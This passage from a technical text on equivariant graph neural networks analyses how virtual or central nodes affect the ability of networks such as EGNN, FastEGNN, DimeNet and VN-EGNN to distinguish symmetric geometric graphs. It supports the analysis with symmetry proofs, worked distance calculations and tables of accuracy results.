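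Finally, the proposition assumes GWL's idealised aggregation, which real networks lack. Sestak and colleagues tested how much this matters on the 4-chains from the previous section, whose end nodes point either to the same side or to opposite sides. They placed the virtual node at a random point on a sphere around the chain, using the same point for both graphs. They then ran plain EGNN on the enlarged graphs, without the three phases. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 training runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

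| Features per node | 1 layer, no virtual node (%) | 1 layer, virtual node (%) | 3 layers, no virtual node (%) | 3 layers, virtual node (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.0 | 65.5 | 50.0 | 84.5 |
| 16 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| 32 | 50.0 | 95.0 | 56.5 | 99.5 |
| 64 | 50.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 128 | 50.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 99.5 |

Three layers are the theoretical minimum without the virtual node, but one is usually enough with it if the features are wide. The experiment avoids the placement problem by giving the virtual node the same position in both graphs, though this is unnecessary for these chains. If each end node is a height $h$ from the line, the centre of mass is $h/3$ from the line when both ends point to the same side, and on the line when they point to opposite sides. A virtual node placed there is therefore at different distances from the nodes in the two graphs.

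Placing the auxiliary node at the centre of mass also separates the two five-node chains that Joshi and colleagues used to show the limits of invariant layers, because the new edges directly give each node's distance from that centre.

### Why a symmetric shape forces the node to the centre

For the output to be independent of how we rotate the input, the virtual node's position $p(G)$ in a geometric graph $G$ must be equivariant:

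$$p(g \cdot G) = g \cdot p(G).$$

If the motion $g$ is a symmetry of the graph, then $g \cdot G = G$ up to relabelling, and the equation becomes $p(G) = g \cdot p(G)$. The node must therefore sit at a point that $g$ leaves in place.

The hexagon and the turned triangles each consist of three pairs of opposite points. If we put the centre at the origin, the map $x \mapsto -x$ swaps the points in every pair and sends edges to edges. The virtual node's position must therefore satisfy $p = -p$, so $p = 0$. A network that distinguishes mirror images must also put the node at the centre, because both shapes are unchanged by half turns about several axes, and these axes meet only there.

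The argument applies to anything an equivariant network computes. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Spectral symmetry fingerprints in equivariant representations*: a structure's equivariant features must lie in the subspace that its symmetries leave fixed. For vectors in the hexagon or the turned triangles, this subspace contains only zero. They use this restriction to identify a structure's symmetry group from the number of independent features of each order.

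FastEGNN's virtual nodes therefore stay at the centre of such a shape in every layer, even when their learned features differ. The extra loss term cannot spread them out, because training changes only the weights and the argument holds for all weights. In simulations, particles usually have velocities that break the symmetry, so the virtual nodes can move away from the centre.

An unordered set of auxiliary nodes can be placed more freely, because a symmetry can swap its members. We could put one node at the centre of each connected piece. The hexagon's auxiliary node would be 1 away from all six corners, and each triangle's would be 0.577 away from its own three corners, so one distance-only layer would separate the graphs. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier networks that use prior knowledge this way, with one virtual node per object or protein chain. As with ring nodes, the program has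 to find the pieces before message passing begins.

### A central node in the hexagon and the turned triangles

Every node of the hexagon and every corner of the turned triangles is 1 away from the centre. With a central node joined to all six nodes, each graph has twelve edges, all of length 1. A distance-only network therefore still cannot tell the two graphs apart, just as it cannot with a virtual node that has no position. The same holds for the triangles stacked directly, whose corners are also 1 from the centre.

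Joining every pair of original nodes doesn't change this. Every original node in the turned triangles and the hexagon already has the same list of distances, and the central node adds one more entry of 1 to all twelve lists. The angles from any spoke to the other five are also the same in both shapes, at 60, 60, 120, 120 and 180 degrees.

When every pair of points is joined, adding a node at the centre of mass never breaks a tie for a distance-only network. Delle Rose and colleagues give a formula that computes a point's distance to the centre of mass from its distances to all the points and a total over the whole cloud. If two clouds tie, their totals agree, and points with the same final colour have the same list of distances. Each colour therefore already determines the distance to the centre, and the new edges add no information. The tied water clusters of Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti also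 stay tied.

FastEGNN leaves even more ties when its original edges are removed. Suppose six identical nodes at rest lie on a sphere of radius 1, with their centre of mass at the sphere's centre. All six are the same distance from the virtual nodes, so they receive the same messages, move in or out by the same factor, and end on a common sphere with equal features. A readout that uses only those features cannot separate the hexagon, the turned triangles, the stacked triangles or the corners of a regular octahedron. Restoring the sides of the hexagon and triangles as edges lets the ordinary EGNN update separate the hexagon from both arrangements of triangles, even without the virtual nodes.

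A central node breaks the tie in the original placement, where the triangles are ten units apart. Their corners are between 4.4 and 5.6 units from the common centre, so one layer that uses only distances can separate them from the hexagon.

### A central node on the cube

The ring of eight and the two squares that Garg and colleagues drew on the corners of a cube are harder to tell apart, because DimeNet cannot distinguish them using bonds and the angles between them. Symmetry again forces the virtual node to the centre in both graphs. The ring is unchanged by a quarter turn about an axis through the centre followed by a reflection in the plane through the centre perpendicular to that axis, and this operation leaves only the centre in place. The two squares are unchanged by quarter turns about an axis and by half turns that swap the squares, and the centre is the only point that all of these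 turns leave in place.

The central node is $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.866$ from every corner. In the enlarged graphs, DimeNet has three types of message. The table leaves out the message sent in the opposite direction along the same edge, which DimeNet ignores.

| Type of message | Number in each graph | Incoming messages it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Corner to corner | 16 | One from a corner at 90°, one from the centre at 54.7° |
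| Corner to centre | 8 | Two from corners, each at 54.7° |
| Centre to corner | 8 | Seven from corners: three at 70.5°, three at 109.5°, one at 180° |

The table is the same for the ring and the squares. If all messages of one type start equal, messages of each type receive the same inputs in both graphs, so messages of the same type stay equal after every layer. The central node therefore does not break the tie, even with distances and angles.

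The angles at the centre don't help because they depend only on the positions of the eight points, which are the same in both graphs, and not on which corners are joined. Joining the corners to the centre also leaves unmeasured the dihedral angles across the sides, which distinguish the ring from the squares.

A central node does separate the ring from the squares when the ring is bent away from the cube into a crown shape. Every node in the ring is then about 1.051 from the centre, so one layer using only distances is enough.

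### Connecting separate pieces

So far the central node has mostly repeated information that the network already had. Sverdlov and Dym proved that every equivariant message-passing network fails when the graph is disconnected. The central node is more useful in this case because a virtual node joins all the pieces.

Take two triangles that lie in one plane with their centres ten units apart, and turn one of them by 180 degrees about its own centre. If the only edges are the sides, no local network can detect the turn. With a virtual node halfway between the triangles, the distances to the corners of the turned triangle change:

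| Direction of one corner | Distances from the virtual node |
|---|---|
| Towards the virtual node | 4.423, 5.312, 5.312 |
| Away from the virtual node | 5.577, 4.738, 4.738 |

A single distance-only layer is enough here. It cannot separate the stacked triangles from the turned ones, because all six corners are at distance 1 from the centre in both arrangements. But in the turned triangles every arrow from the centre to a corner has an exact opposite, while in the stacked triangles none does. GWL stores all six arrows, so it separates the two arrangements in one round.

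A network that adds up ordinary vectors may still fail. If the six corners are alike, the central node gives the vectors between it and the corners equal weight, and they add up to zero in both arrangements. By the symmetry argument, the central node's vector must also be zero in every later layer. The corners of one triangle then receive no direction from the other, so the network cannot detect the twist between them. Both EGNN and EGENNET have this problem, however many vectors EGENNET stores per node.

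Labels can remove the symmetry. Suppose each triangle has corners labelled A, B and C, and that matching corners line up vertically in the stacked arrangement. The central node now adds only the arrows to the two A corners. Their vertical parts cancel, and their horizontal parts add up to a vector of length 1.155. When we turn the upper triangle by 60 degrees, the length falls to 1, so ordinary vectors can now separate the two arrangements.

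For identical corners, the network needs richer measurements. Features of order 3 work, as in ethane, because the patterns of the two triangles add up when the triangles are stacked and cancel when one is turned. Angles at the centre also work, because those between a corner of one triangle and the three corners of the other are 109.5, 146.4 and 146.4 degrees in the stacked arrangement, and 120, 120 and 180 degrees in the turned one.

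Connecting a graph is therefore enough for idealised aggregation, but not for every network with vectors. Sverdlov and Dym's guarantee for EGENNET does not cover graphs with a node at the centre of mass, because it assumes generic positions. That node's position is never generic, since its coordinates are always the average of the other nodes' coordinates.

### Moving the node off the centre

We can break more ties by putting the node somewhere else, but then the output depends on our choice. Suppose we put it 1 unit from the centre of the hexagon or the turned triangles, and it adds up the fourth powers of its distances to the six nodes. Let $u$ be the cosine of the angle between the node's direction and the axis of the shape, which is perpendicular to the hexagon or passes through the centres of both triangles. The totals are

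$$36 - 12u^2 \ \text{ for the hexagon}, \qquad 28 + 12u^2 \ \text{ for the turned triangles}.$$

As the node moves over the sphere, the hexagon's total ranges from 24 to 36 and the triangles' total from 28 to 40. A total below 28 can only come from the hexagon, and one above 36 only from the triangles. A node placed in a random direction gives one of these totals about 18% of the time for either shape. Any other total could come from either shape, and two placements of the node for the same hexagon usually give different totals.

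Averaging the total over all directions removes the dependence on placement, but it can also remove the difference between the two shapes. Here the average total is 32 for both. The average of the cubed total differs, so a network that averages a suitable function of the total can still separate them.

A better network could in principle use the off-centre virtual node without its output depending on where that node is. In almost any position, the virtual node is at a different distance from each of the six original nodes, which gives each of them its own colour. If every pair is joined, the next layer can then recover all the distances between the original nodes. Those distances are the same wherever the virtual node is, so the readout doesn't have to depend on its position. GeoNGNN similarly marks a node, but it does this for every node in turn and so needs no arbitrary choice.

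VN-EGNN is trained to learn this independence. Its virtual nodes start on a Fibonacci grid, which consists of almost evenly spaced points on a sphere whose radius is the distance from the protein's centre to its farthest atom. Sestak and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that the output turns with the protein and the grid if both turn together, but the proposition does not cover turning the protein alone. They therefore rotate the grid at random for each protein in every training epoch, so that the network learns to give similar predictions for all orientations.

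To test the result, they turned the proteins at random inside the grid and measured the success rate again.

| Dataset | Mean success rate (%) | Standard deviation across rotations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| COACH420 | 61.2 | 0.5 |
| HOLO4K | 52.4 | 0.2 |
| PDBbind2020 | 70.2 | 0.1 |

The rates hardly change, which is good enough for finding binding sites. But each rate is an average over a whole dataset, so it could stay the same while predictions improve for some proteins and worsen for others. Approximate independence is also weak support for separating a tie, because if two outputs differ by less than the change from rotating the grid, the difference is not evidence that the structures are different.

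Sestak and colleagues suggest replacing the random rotation with one computed from the protein. The grid could be aligned with the directions in which the atoms are most and least spread out, which principal component analysis finds. They note that this fails in degenerate cases, which they say have probability zero for proteins. The symmetric ties in this section are such cases. The hexagon is equally spread out in every direction within its plane, the turned triangles in every direction perpendicular to their axis, and the corners of the cube in every direction. The analysis does not single out any of those directions, so the grid's orientation is again arbitrary.
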